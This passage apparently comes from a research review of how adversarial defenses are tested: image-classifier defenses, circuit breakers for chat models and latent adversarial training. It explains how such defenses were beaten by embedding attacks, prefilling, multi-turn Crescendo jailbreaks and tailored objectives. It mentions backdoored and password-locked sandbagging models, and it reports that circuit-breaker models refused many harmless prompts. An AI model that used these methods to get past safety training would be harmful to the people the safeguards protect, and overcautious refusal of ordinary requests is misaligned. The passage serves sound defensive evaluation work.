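Standard attacks failed against this defense, even when they changed the photographs by three times the usual amount. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the four measures did not matter equally, so they compared them and found that only one, the error in reconstructing the label, differed much between labels. An attack on that measure alone reduced accuracy to below 5%, and the detector in the fourth step caught only 10% of the altered photographs.

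They then tried to fool the detector directly, which was slow and did not work. A much simpler attack did. Everything after the first step depends on the photograph only through its activations. If Φ stands for the borrowed layers, *f* for the rest of the defense and *xₜ* for an ordinary photograph with a different label, then

$$\Phi(x') = \Phi(x_t) \;\Rightarrow\; f(\Phi(x')) = f(\Phi(x_t))$$

If an attacker makes the altered image *x′* produce nearly the same activations as *xₜ*, the classifier therefore gives *x′* the label of *xₜ*, and the detector finds nothing unusual. This attack, known as a feature adversary, succeeded every time, and the attacker did not need to understand the random draws, the four measures or the detector.

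A similar attack defeated another of the thirteen defenses, a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks how much the classifier's logits change. The attack altered an image so that its logits matched those of an ordinary image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such matching is hard on an adversarially trained network, and they leave open how well the detector would work with such a network.

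The Max-Mahalanobis loss, another of the thirteen, also relied on internal features. It trains a network to place each image's features near a fixed point for its label, and the classifier picks the label with the nearest point. The original evaluation attacked probabilities computed from the distances to these points. The probabilities were so extreme that the search for adversarial images worked badly. An attack that instead moved the features toward the points for wrong labels reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

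### A defense whose authors "seemed to have done everything right"

Tramèr and colleagues expected asymmetrical adversarial training to withstand adaptive attacks. The defense uses one detector per label, adversarially trained to give low scores to altered images with any other label. In one version, an ordinary classifier picks a label, and the detector for that label can reject the image. The other version picks the label whose detector gives the highest score, and rejects the image if that score is too low.

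The defense was simple and had no obvious source of gradient masking. The paper evaluated the detectors separately and then evaluated the whole system with an attack designed for it. It also showed that when an attacker could change an image without limit to raise a detector's score, the result was a recognizable object of that detector's class, as happens with other robust networks.

The flaw was in the quantity their attack tried to raise. For the version without a separate classifier, this was the highest score from any detector for a wrong class. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 3 on the cat detector and 1 on the dog detector, and an altered version scores 7 and 5. The quantity has risen from 1 to 5, but the label is still "cat". So even an attack that found the highest possible value could fail to change the label. Tramèr and colleagues call such an objective inconsistent, because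 a higher value does not always mean a better attack.

The new attack replaced the earlier objective with one that raises a chosen wrong label's score above all the others. It tried each wrong label in turn and kept the best result. With thresholds that reject 5% of ordinary images, accuracy fell from 55% to 37%. In the version of the defense with a separate classifier, it fell from 30% to 11%.

They believe the remaining 37% accuracy is close to the true figure, because doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. This is a judgment about how well they searched for attacks, since they have no mathematical proof.

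### Ten rules for testing a defense

Three of the people who ran these retests (Carlini, Wieland Brendel and Aleksander Mądry) had helped to write a guide to such tests the year before. The main recommendations of Carlini and colleagues come down to ten rules:

1. State a precise threat model, and assume that the attacker knows how the defense works.
2. Design attacks for this defense, and run them on the whole of it.
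3. Release the code and the trained model.
4. Report accuracy on ordinary inputs, including how many the defense wrongly rejects.
5. Check that stronger attackers do better: many steps should beat one, larger changes should beat smaller ones, and an attack with no limit should always succeed.
6. Use attacks that differ in kind, including one without gradients and one that transfers from a similar model.
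7. Confirm that the search has finished, for example by doubling the number of steps.
8. Average over any randomness, and find a substitute for any step that has no useful derivative.
9. Count an input as a failure if any of the attacks succeeds on it.
10. Try the attacks that broke similar defenses, and compare with earlier work at its corrected accuracy, not the accuracy its authors first claimed.

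The third rule has a practical reason. Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR 2018 defenses as attacking them. Code sharing had improved by 2020, when Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for all thirteen defenses they tested.

The unlimited-attack check in rule 5 takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the defense. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who may change each one by up to 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid gray. A classifier has to give all these gray images the same label, which is correct for only one in ten if there are ten equally common labels. If accuracy is still well above 10% when changes of 0.5 are allowed, the attack is failing to find changes that certainly exist.

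*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* reported this check but misinterpreted the result. The defense uses several networks, each trained on a different yes-or-no question, and determines the label from the pattern of answers. Accuracy was still almost 40% with changes of 0.5, but the paper took the steep fall from the starting value as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues found a series of logarithms and exponentials in the code that made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed these and changed the attack's objective, accuracy at the ordinary limit fell from 57% to below 20%, and repeated attempts brought it under 5%.

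The original evaluation of a speech-recognition defense among the thirteen contained a similar warning sign, because the attack sometimes failed even with no limit on how much it could change the recording. Tramèr and colleagues evaded that defense every time, with changes only slightly larger than those needed against an undefended system.

### When the warning signs became a test to pass

The first item on Carlini and colleagues' checklist is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. They expected some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and noted that adversarial training by Mądry's group, one of the strongest defenses, did not satisfy all of them.

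Athalye's group had listed five signs of gradient masking, and many papers treated the absence of all five as evidence that a defense did not depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight such papers and presents a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how strong the noise should be. The paper that introduced this defense had reported none of the five signs.

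Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes. In one comparison, accuracy under a standard iterative attack was 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it. When they averaged the gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, so the noise had made it less robust than adversarial training alone. In every variant they tried, on two kinds of network, the noise appeared to improve robustness under the standard attack but reduced it when they averaged the gradient.

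Finding a sign from the list is therefore good evidence that a test has failed, but finding none is weak evidence that it has worked. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding the averaged attack to the list, but concede that the longer list would still miss some failed tests.

### AutoAttack

Another response to bad evaluations was to remove the evaluator's choices. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) observed that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 guidance could fail to test a defense properly, because they had to tune the attacks for each new defense. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to adjust.

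Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step size. They start with large steps, halve them when progress stalls, and resume from the best point so far. One uses the ordinary loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident, as it did with defensive distillation. The other uses a new loss that avoids the problem:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

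Here *z_y* is the logit of the correct label, and *z₍₁₎* and *z₍₃₎* are the largest and third-largest logits. If the correct label has a logit of 5 and the next two have 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss at −0.5, so inflated logits can't mask a network's gradients. On one CIFAR-10 network, the attack with the ordinary loss left accuracy at 79.7%, compared with 81.3% on unaltered images. The attack with the new loss reduced it to 41.2%.

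The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients. The defense is counted as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds, as rule 9 requires.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers. Accuracy was lower than originally reported for every model but one, where the difference was 0.03 percentage points. It dropped by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. Two of the defenses dealt with hidden layers. One, by Kumari and colleagues, addressed the weakness of the hidden layers in adversarially trained networks. Its accuracy fell only from 53.0% to 49.1%, still about five points above the original adversarial training of Mądry's group. The other, by Mustafa and colleagues, restricted where images could lie in the hidden space, and its accuracy fell from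 32.3% to 0.28%.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimum test, and Tramèr and colleagues showed why passing it isn't enough. Both groups tested four of the same defenses. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the attacks Tramèr and colleagues tailored to each defense succeeded completely. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many defenses, such as those that detect and reject adversarial images.

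### RobustBench and accuracy today

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to set up a public ranking of robust image classifiers. The ranking excludes three kinds of defense, which overlap closely with the three kinds of gradient masking: those whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices, and those that run an optimization search on each input. The organizers exclude them because no standard attack tests them reliably, and accept that the exclusion may bias the ranking.

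They also made the program warn that a result may be unreliable when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient attacks achieved. k-Winners-Take-All triggered this warning, and repeating Square Attack with 30 restarts reduced the defense's accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. Anyone may submit a tailored attack, and the ranking shows each defense's lowest accuracy under any attack.

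According to RobustBench, the highest such figure on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8 brightness levels is 73.71%, compared with 44.04% for the original network from Mądry's group. The leading network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first.

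Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, instead gives the record as 75.28%, for a network with an addition called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in internal features. That is the AutoAttack figure. A tailored attack reduced it to 73.10%, which is lower than the same network scores without MeanSparse. Two other entries in the ranking follow the same pattern:

| Addition | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, tailored attack |
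|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the leading network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all three cases AutoAttack showed an improvement that disappeared when someone designed an attack for the addition.

Robust networks are also still less accurate on ordinary images. Bunzel compared 41 robust CIFAR-10 networks with conventionally trained ones of the same design and found the robust ones 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average.

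Perfect robust accuracy may be impossible at this limit, because some of the altered images are no longer clear to people either. *Adversarial Robustness Limits* tested this with a small group of people and GPT-4 on the 2,629 images that the leading network misclassified under attack, and found 727 invalid as test images. This experiment and a projection from larger networks and better data both give a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%.

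### What researchers had learned by 2020

Defenders needed to attack their own work, but failure to break it was weak evidence that it was safe. Carlini and colleagues explain that the task is hard because researchers who have spent a long time trying to make a defense work must suddenly try just as hard to prove that it doesn't, and because mistakes in an attack are hard to notice. Outsiders were more likely to find these mistakes, but few looked. In 2019, about one paper retested existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

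Tramèr and colleagues also warned against copying their attacks. They argued that for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. They advised authors to concentrate on tailored attacks, move the standard ones to an appendix, and keep each attack as simple as possible, because every added part can introduce an error.

Adversarial training remained the main exception to these failures. Croce and Hein found that the most robust defenses in their survey were variations on it, and that several methods published with claims of record robustness were less robust than the 2017 original. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists poor scaling and narrow protection among the drawbacks of adversarial training.

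## Circuit breakers and how they fared in later tests

Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed an alternative to adversarial training in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). They thought adversarial training protected language models too narrowly and usually reduced their abilities in proportion to the robustness it added. They wanted to alter the internal states from which a model produces harmful text. If those states no longer work, the model can't finish a harmful answer, whatever prompt the attacker used. They called this circuit breaking because it interrupts the model partway through.

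Four members of the team had worked on robustness tests. Zou, Phan and Dan Hendrycks had helped build HarmBench, and Maksym Andriushchenko had helped set up RobustBench. The team presented the paper at NeurIPS, one of the three conferences that had accepted the thirteen defenses broken in 2020.

### Representation rerouting

The main version of the method, representation rerouting (RR), starts with two copies of a chat model. One stays frozen as a record of the original activations. The other is trained on two collections of text through a small set of added weights.

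The harmful collection consists of requests and answers written by a language model without safety training. Zou and colleagues removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench's, to avoid training on the test data. The method must change the activations that produce harmful answers rather than refusals, but Llama-3 refuses most harmful requests, so they added harmful answers without the requests that would have triggered a refusal. This reduced the average success rate of six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

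The retained collection contains text on which the model should behave as before. It includes ordinary conversations, harmless questions that sound harmful and, for Llama-3, harmful requests followed by refusals. Leaving out the refusals made the model even harder to attack (0.6%) but less capable.

Each training step has four parts:

1. Run both copies on a few examples from each collection and record their activations at two layers.
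2. For the harmful text, measure how closely the new activations point in the same direction as the original ones.
3. For the retained text, measure the distance between the new activations and the original ones.
4. Adjust the added weights to lower a weighted sum of the two measurements.

If *h* is the list of activations in the frozen copy and *h′* the list in the copy being trained, the two losses are

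$$L_{\text{harm}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{h \cdot h'}{\|h\|\,\|h'\|}\right) \qquad L_{\text{retain}} = \|h - h'\|_2$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when they are treated as arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0.

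Suppose the original activations are just two numbers, (3, 4). The losses for some possible new activations are:

| New activations | Cosine | Loss if the text is harmful | Loss if the text is retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (30, 40) | 1 | 1 | 45 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.4 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 7.1 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 | 10 |

On harmful text, the circuit-breaker loss depends only on the direction of the activations, so making them ten times larger doesn't change it. The loss falls to zero when the activations have turned 90 degrees from their original direction, and turning them further doesn't lower it. On retained text, any change to the activations increases the loss.

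The loss on harmful text trains the model to move its activations away from their original direction but does not specify a new one. In Llama-3-8B, each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, so 4,095 independent directions lie at right angles to the original. None of these has to correspond to a refusal, and under attack the defended model often begins a harmful answer and then produces meaningless text. An earlier method, RMU, instead pushed harmful activations toward one fixed random direction.

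The balance between the losses changes during training. At step *t* of *T*, the total is

$$L = \alpha\left(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\right)L_{\text{harm}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,L_{\text{retain}}$$

For Llama-3, *α* was 10 and training ran for 150 steps. The weights on the harmful and retained losses started at about 10 and 0, reached 7.5 and 2.5 halfway through, and ended at 5 each, so training first disrupted the harmful activations and then increasingly repaired any damage to the rest. Training took 20 minutes on one data-center graphics processor, about as long as it took to produce a single attack input with GCG in the HarmBench experiments.

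Zou and colleagues checked that the training had the intended effect inside the model. They gave both versions of Llama-3 the opening words of a harmful answer and compared the activations at each layer using cosine similarity. Little had changed at layer 5, which comes before the first layer they had targeted. From layer 10 onward the similarity changed sharply, often before the model had produced a word of its own.

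### The "attack-agnostic" argument

Zou and colleagues called their method "attack-agnostic" because they believed that the representation that produces a harmful output does not depend on which attack elicited it. A defender would then need only a good set of harmful outputs to train on. They added that a language model produces its answer in many steps and an attacker has to keep control throughout, whereas fooling a classifier takes only one wrong label.

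This argument depends on the empirical claim that a harmful answer produces much the same activations inside the model however the attacker obtained it. If some input produces the answer while the activations resemble those for harmless text, the rerouting does not take effect. Attackers exploited a similar gap in 2020 to defeat a classifier that relied on internal features, using inputs whose activations copied those of an ordinary photograph.

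The protection also depends on the training examples. Zou and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3 on one category of harm at a time and attacked each version with requests from the other categories. How well the protection carried over depended largely on how similar the categories were, and it carried over better from broad categories than from narrow ones such as cybercrime. The choice of category mattered less for Mistral-7B, a model with little refusal training.

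### What the original tests measured

The main evaluation used ten tests on HarmBench requests, eight of which involved only text. In one of these, prefilling, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The other two tests were the embedding attack, which alters the numbers that represent the input, and the RepE attack, which alters the model's activations directly. The figures below are attack success rates in percent.

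| Test | Llama-3-8B | With RR | Mistral-7B | With RR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Prefilling | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Embedding attack | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
| RepE attack | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| Average of all ten | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

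Circuit breakers lowered scores on standard tests of ability by less than 1%. The Mistral model that the HarmBench team had adversarially trained on GCG did slightly better than circuit breakers against GCG, which succeeded 7.8% of the time. But attacks succeeded against it 31.7% of the time on average over the ten tests, and its score for following instructions fell from 7.6 to 6.0 out of 10. This is good evidence that circuit breakers generalized better than that form of adversarial training.

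The averages include the plain requests and are a poor guide to the success rate of an attacker who can pick the best method. PAIR alone succeeded on nearly a quarter of requests against the defended Mistral. Zou and colleagues also tuned their training settings on static attack inputs from HarmBench's validation set, and none of the ten tests used an attack designed specifically for circuit breakers. They did limit their conclusions to single-turn conversations, in which the user sends one message and gets one answer.

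"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" also tests the defense on tool use and image inputs. When Llama-3 was forced to begin its reply by calling a software tool, it carried out 82% of harmful requests without circuit breakers and 14% with them. The image test used projected gradient descent, the reference attack from Mądry's group, to alter the image given to a version of Mistral that accepts images. The model complied with 91.0% of harmful requests without the defense and 14.3% with it.

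Zou and colleagues contrasted the image result with image classifiers, which had never resisted that attack without a steep loss of accuracy. But an attacker needs only one wrong label to fool a classifier, while a harmful answer requires the model to continue for many words, and the defense can interrupt it at any point. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that circuit breakers would not stop an attack that only changes a label, because no label is harmful in itself.

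### Cygnet

The paper also introduced Cygnet, a version of Llama-3-8B that combines circuit breakers with other ways of controlling activations. In nine of the ten tests, no attack succeeded. In the tenth, the embedding attack succeeded on 7.9% of requests, so the average success rate across all ten was 0.8%.

Zou did this work at Gray Swan, a company that sells security tests and safeguards for AI systems. At its public launch on 16 July, Gray Swan (2024) announced Cygnet as one of its first two products. Anyone could try it free on a web page, and customers could pay for API access or run it on their own machines. On the product page, *Embrace the Future of Secure AI with Cygnet*, Gray Swan invites users to stress-test the model and concedes that no existing model "can guarantee absolute safety and security".

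Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker reported breaking Cygnet in three hours. The report shows that the model could be broken despite its 0% scores, but it doesn't give a success rate to compare with them. The retests that measured success rates used models with circuit breakers alone.

### A test that should have succeeded every time

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In the embedding test, the attacker sets those numbers directly, and they need not match any real word. The attacker can therefore follow the gradient in small steps, as with the pixels of an image, which removes the main obstacle to attacking text. Zou and colleagues called this threat model "unrealistically strong" and used it as a stand-in for the worst case.

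Success rates of 9.6% and 15.7% should have been a warning, because the attacker had white-box access and no limit on how far the embeddings could move. Under the unlimited-attack check from the image literature, failure in these conditions suggests a poor search. Language models have no exact counterpart to the solid gray image, which proves that a successful attack on an image classifier exists. But the same results contained a second sign of a poor search: against the undefended Llama-3, the embedding attack succeeded less often than prefilling, which involves no optimization.

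In July 2024, Schwinn and Geisler repeated the test on the two models that Zou's team had released. Schwinn had co-written the work that Zou's team cited for this kind of attack. Schwinn and Geisler found that the original search was very sensitive to its step size. They made three simple changes to the attack, and without any tuning, the new version succeeded on every request against both models.

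Zou and colleagues had reported that circuit breakers cut the success rate of embedding attacks on Llama-3 from 80.4% to 9.6%. With a competent search, the retest reached 100% on both the defended and undefended models. This corrects the original claim but doesn't reveal a weakness specific to circuit breakers. The defense may still have made the models harder to break, which equal success rates wouldn't show. Defensive distillation had a similar small benefit, since attackers had to change the image somewhat more.

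The result matters less for a chatbot on a company's servers, because its users can only send text. Anyone who can set the embeddings of an open-weight model can also fine-tune it. Zou and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks, which later toolkits such as *TamperBench* (2026) run alongside attacks on activations.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

Within days of the release, the research group Confirm Labs published a short post, *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, with three findings. The most concrete was that the defended Llama-3 refused 38.5% of a sample of harmless prompts, while the original refused 4%.

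The prompts came from *OR-Bench* (2024), which measures over-refusal with 80,000 automatically generated prompts meant to be harmless but likely to be refused. *OR-Bench* tested 32 models and found that most of those that refused a larger share of harmful requests also refused a larger share of harmless ones.

Zou and colleagues had measured over-refusal as well, on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Refusals by Llama-3 rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, well below the 20.6% of Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time. One reader of the post asked why the two benchmarks disagreed so much, and suggested that WildChat might be the more relevant one because it resembles ordinary use. Confirm Labs then ran five models on both, using 200 requests from WildChat:

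| Model | Refusals on WildChat | Refusals on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers | 9% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 20% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.5% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The WildChat results broadly matched Zou's. After reading the prompts that at least one model had refused, the Confirm Labs researcher concluded that most of the refusals had little to do with danger. For example, the Claude models declined to write about copyrighted characters or asked for clarification, and the automated judge sometimes counted an ordinary answer as a refusal. On OR-Bench, whose prompts sit near the border between harmless and harmful, the defended Llama-3's results differed greatly from those of the other four models.

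The researcher suspected that the defended model was reacting to particular words. The model refused to help someone with Covid get treatment after the writer added that they did not want to break the law. Another reader replied that this could be only part of the explanation, because the model also refused harmful requests phrased as euphemisms or translated into French.

Another objection was that a model may reasonably refuse a harmless request that sounds suspicious. Confirm Labs agreed that developers can draw that line where they like, but pointed out that the easiest way to make a model harder to attack is to make it refuse more. This makes some of the improvement less impressive, though it doesn't invalidate the original comparison. A fair test would compare models at the same rate of over-refusal. The test that Zou and colleagues used to show a modest drawback was not sensitive to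 the kind of refusal that had increased most.

Later measurements suggest that the OR-Bench result extends beyond the released model and that benchmark. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained their own circuit-breaker models, using harmful examples that included some multi-turn conversations. Llama-3-8B's over-refusal rate rose on all four benchmarks, including from 8% to 36% on OR-Bench and from 13.67% to 52% on PHTest. On OR-Bench, the rate also rose from 4.33% to 55% for Mistral-7B and from 1.67% to 34% for Qwen2.5-7B.

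Lu and colleagues trace the over-refusal to harmless prompts whose activations lie close to those of harmful text, so that the rerouting disrupts both. They added a third loss to push the two groups apart. With this loss, Llama-3 refused 8% of OR-Bench prompts, as few as the original model, and resisted the attacks in their tests about as well as the standard circuit-breaker version. Much of the over-refusal therefore came from the way the method separates harmful from harmless text. However, the new version still refused 28.67% of PHTest prompts, about twice the original model's rate.

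### One successful attack, and what it was worth

The other two findings in the Confirm Labs post concerned attacks. Gradient attacks on language models usually search for an input that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen phrase of agreement, in the hope that it will then continue. GCG and the embedding attack in the original evaluation both relied on such a phrase. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* argues that every attack in that evaluation did, but the RepE attack changes activations and the multilingual attack only translates the request. Confirm Labs tried a different kind of opening, got a harmful answer, and called this a "moderate" vulnerability.

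A critic in the discussion objected that Confirm Labs had adjusted the opening on a single request and then tested it on that same request. The method also required a person or a second model to write a plausible opening, which the critic thought a defender could easily train against. The Confirm Labs researcher replied that this was only the fourth opening they had tried, and that no model had yet come close to resisting the whole range of possible openings.

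The disagreement was partly about what a robustness test should measure. Another participant argued that one example is informative because a defense has to survive the worst case. The critic wanted to know how much harder the attack had become. If circuit breakers quadrupled the number of attempts needed for each success, and the attack still worked only inconsistently, that would be a strong result for the defense. The critic also warned that the answer from an apparent jailbreak can lack the technical detail a malicious user would need.

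Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different claims. A single success refutes the claim that the model can't produce a harmful answer. It doesn't provide an attack success rate to compare with the 2.5% that Zou and colleagues reported for GCG.

For the third finding, Confirm Labs guided the search by the model's internal activations instead of a chosen opening. They reported that this attack easily broke the defended model, even when it had to read as fluent text, but their post doesn't give a success rate. This attack comes closer to an adaptive attack on a latent-space defense. The same researcher still called circuit breakers a major step forward and thought they generalized better than most defenses.

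### Conversations with several turns

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues tested the limit Zou's team had placed on its own claims. They used Crescendo, an attack that begins with harmless questions and gradually builds on the model's own replies. Human testers had already got past circuit breakers in multi-turn conversations.

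The Microsoft team automated the attack and ran it 20 times for each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded in 64.2% of attempts against the original Llama-3 and in 54.2% against the released circuit-breaker model. With the defense, success fell from 55.6% to 7.1% on one goal and rose from 52.9% to 62.5% on another, though the rise could be chance because there were so few attempts. The percentages are approximate because the language model that judged the answers did not always apply the team's definition of success. The team therefore carried out five more attacks by hand and confirmed that all five obtained the harmful answer.

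They then used these five conversations to examine the premise of the attack-agnostic argument. First they trained a classifier on the defended model's activations to distinguish the harmful text in Zou's training data from the retained text. It classified 99.9% of unseen examples correctly. Next they varied what came before the final harmful answer in each conversation, keeping the answer's wording fixed.

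The classifier labeled most of the answer as harmless when it followed the whole conversation, but labeled much more of the same answer as harmful when it followed a direct request for the harmful material. In most cases, the share labeled harmful dropped sharply once the context included one earlier exchange.

If a harmful answer had the same representation regardless of the attack, the preceding text should have made little difference. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each message in a Crescendo conversation lacks an obvious sign of harm, so the model's activations stay in a region that the defense was trained to preserve. They caution that the classifier may have detected a difference other than harmfulness. Even so, the activations during these attacks were unlike the harmful ones in the training data, and the defense did not generalize to them.

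When the team put an entire conversation into a single message, the classifier gave nearly the same results and the model generally still complied, so the number of turns was not the decisive factor. This attack is impractical because the attacker would have to write the model's side of the conversation, but it suggests that the limits of the original claim were drawn in the wrong place. Circuit breakers failed on harmful answers in an unfamiliar context, even when that context fit in one turn.

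In experiments by Lu and colleagues, training circuit breakers on multi-turn examples reduced the success rates of three multi-turn attacks on Llama-3: Crescendo's fell from 34% to 10%, ActorAttack's from 58.5% to 16.5%, and RedQueen's from 25% to 0.5%. None of these attacks was designed for the retrained models, so the results don't show how the models would fare against an adaptive attacker. The improvement also required the defender to anticipate a type of attack, which the attack-agnostic approach was supposed to make unnecessary.

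### What remains of the claim

The defense held up well against some attacks. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) describes a model that produces large numbers of nonsensical attack strings. Its creators applied circuit breakers to Llama-2-7B with Zou's published code, then got harmful answers to none of 100 test requests and to 10 of 520 in a second set. However, they had developed the strings on the undefended Llama-2, so this was a test of transfer, and a weak one by the standards of the image literature.

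Attacks with different objectives did better. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang et al., 2025) reported a 25% success rate against circuit breakers, ten times that of GCG. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) reported that an objective based on reinforcement learning raised the success rate on Llama-3 from 2% to 23%, and to 50% on a subset of requests. As with several image defenses, the standard attack's low success rate was partly due to its objective.

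These text attacks still failed on at least half of the requests, whereas the best attacks on many image defenses succeeded every time. Some of this difference comes from the difficulty of searching over text, because the defended models did no better than undefended ones in the one test that removed that difficulty. Some may also come from real protection, but the published results don't show how much each factor contributes.

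The method has also resisted tampering in a different setting. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes experiments on a model that hides an ability unless the user supplies a password. One fixed edit to the model's activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability. After the researchers applied representation rerouting to the locked state, the same edit recovered nothing, and fine-tuning and two other methods recovered at most 19%. They explain that the rerouting operates each time the model runs, so it undoes a fixed change made at an earlier layer. They tested only four training runs and limit the finding to fixed changes, noting that Schwinn and Geisler's attack, which runs a new search for each input, does break circuit breakers.

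Circuit breakers therefore still appear to reduce the success of many known single-message attacks, with 20 minutes of training and little effect on general ability. The evidence does not support the stronger claims that they withstand a worst-case attacker and work regardless of the attack used. Models trained with them also refuse harmless questions more often than the original test indicated, at least when the questions concern sensitive subjects.

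## Latent adversarial training and how it fared in later tests

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a new attack at every training step, as Mądry's group did for images, whereas circuit-breaker training uses a fixed collection of harmful text and no attacker. LAT's attack changes the model's activations rather than its input, which avoids the slow search over tokens. LAT's developers also hoped that changes to the activations could stand in for jailbreaks that nobody had written yet.

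### Origins in image classification

Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) found in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* that networks trained by Mądry's method resisted small changes to an image, but that small changes to their hidden-layer activations still made them misclassify it. The researchers therefore continued the training with attacks on both the image and one hidden layer.

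To decide how far the attacker could change that layer, they measured how far real adversarial images moved it. If *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations, the limit was

$$\varepsilon \propto \text{mean}_x\, \|f(x) - f(x_{\text{adv}})\|_\infty$$

This limit grows with the activations, so a network can't make the attack harmless by inflating them, the way Goodfellow's networks did in 2014.

On CIFAR-10, two extra passes through the training data with LAT gave 53.0% accuracy under a 100-step attack, compared with 46.2% for the same amount of ordinary adversarial training and 46.4% for training with random noise in the hidden layer. Accuracy on unaltered images was slightly higher with LAT, at 87.8%. In an independent test with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein found that the LAT network was still modestly more robust than the original from Mądry's group.

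### Training against unknown failures

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used the method for a different purpose, to fix failures that developers had not yet found. Developers usually train a model against failures they already know about. One example of an unknown failure is a backdoor, or trojan, a hidden behavior that someone plants by tampering with the training data and that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. Nobody can search all possible inputs for the trigger, but changing the activations might set off the behavior without it.

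Casper and colleagues excluded attackers with access to the activations from their threat model. They changed activations only during training, and tested the trained model on unfamiliar inputs.

"Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training" tested LAT on several models with planted backdoors. Each model was then trained further on clean data, using LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random changes to activations. On an ImageNet classifier, LAT gave the best combinations of accuracy on clean images and robustness, both to the backdoors and to 18 types of attack that the training had not used. The advantage on a text classifier was only about 1%. On Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed backdoors better than adversarial training with one dataset and worse with another. In some runs, both methods made a backdoor more entrenched.

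The team did not test jailbreaks. They found LAT harder to configure than adversarial training because the results depended on the choice of layer and there was no principled way to set the size of the change.

### The training objective

A model can be written as *g*(*f*(*x*)), where *f* turns the input *x* into activations at a chosen layer and *g* turns those activations into an output. Casper's team used the objective

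$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The inner step looks for a change *δ* to the activations, no larger than *ε*, that makes the model do badly. The outer step trains the weights *θ* to give the desired output *y* despite that change. Adversarial training on images has the same form, except that *δ* applies to the input image *x*.

This attack is untargeted, which means that it pushes the model away from the desired output without aiming at any other. If the desired output is a refusal, gibberish would count as a success. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, introduced a targeted version, in which the attack aims for a particular harmful answer *ỹ*:

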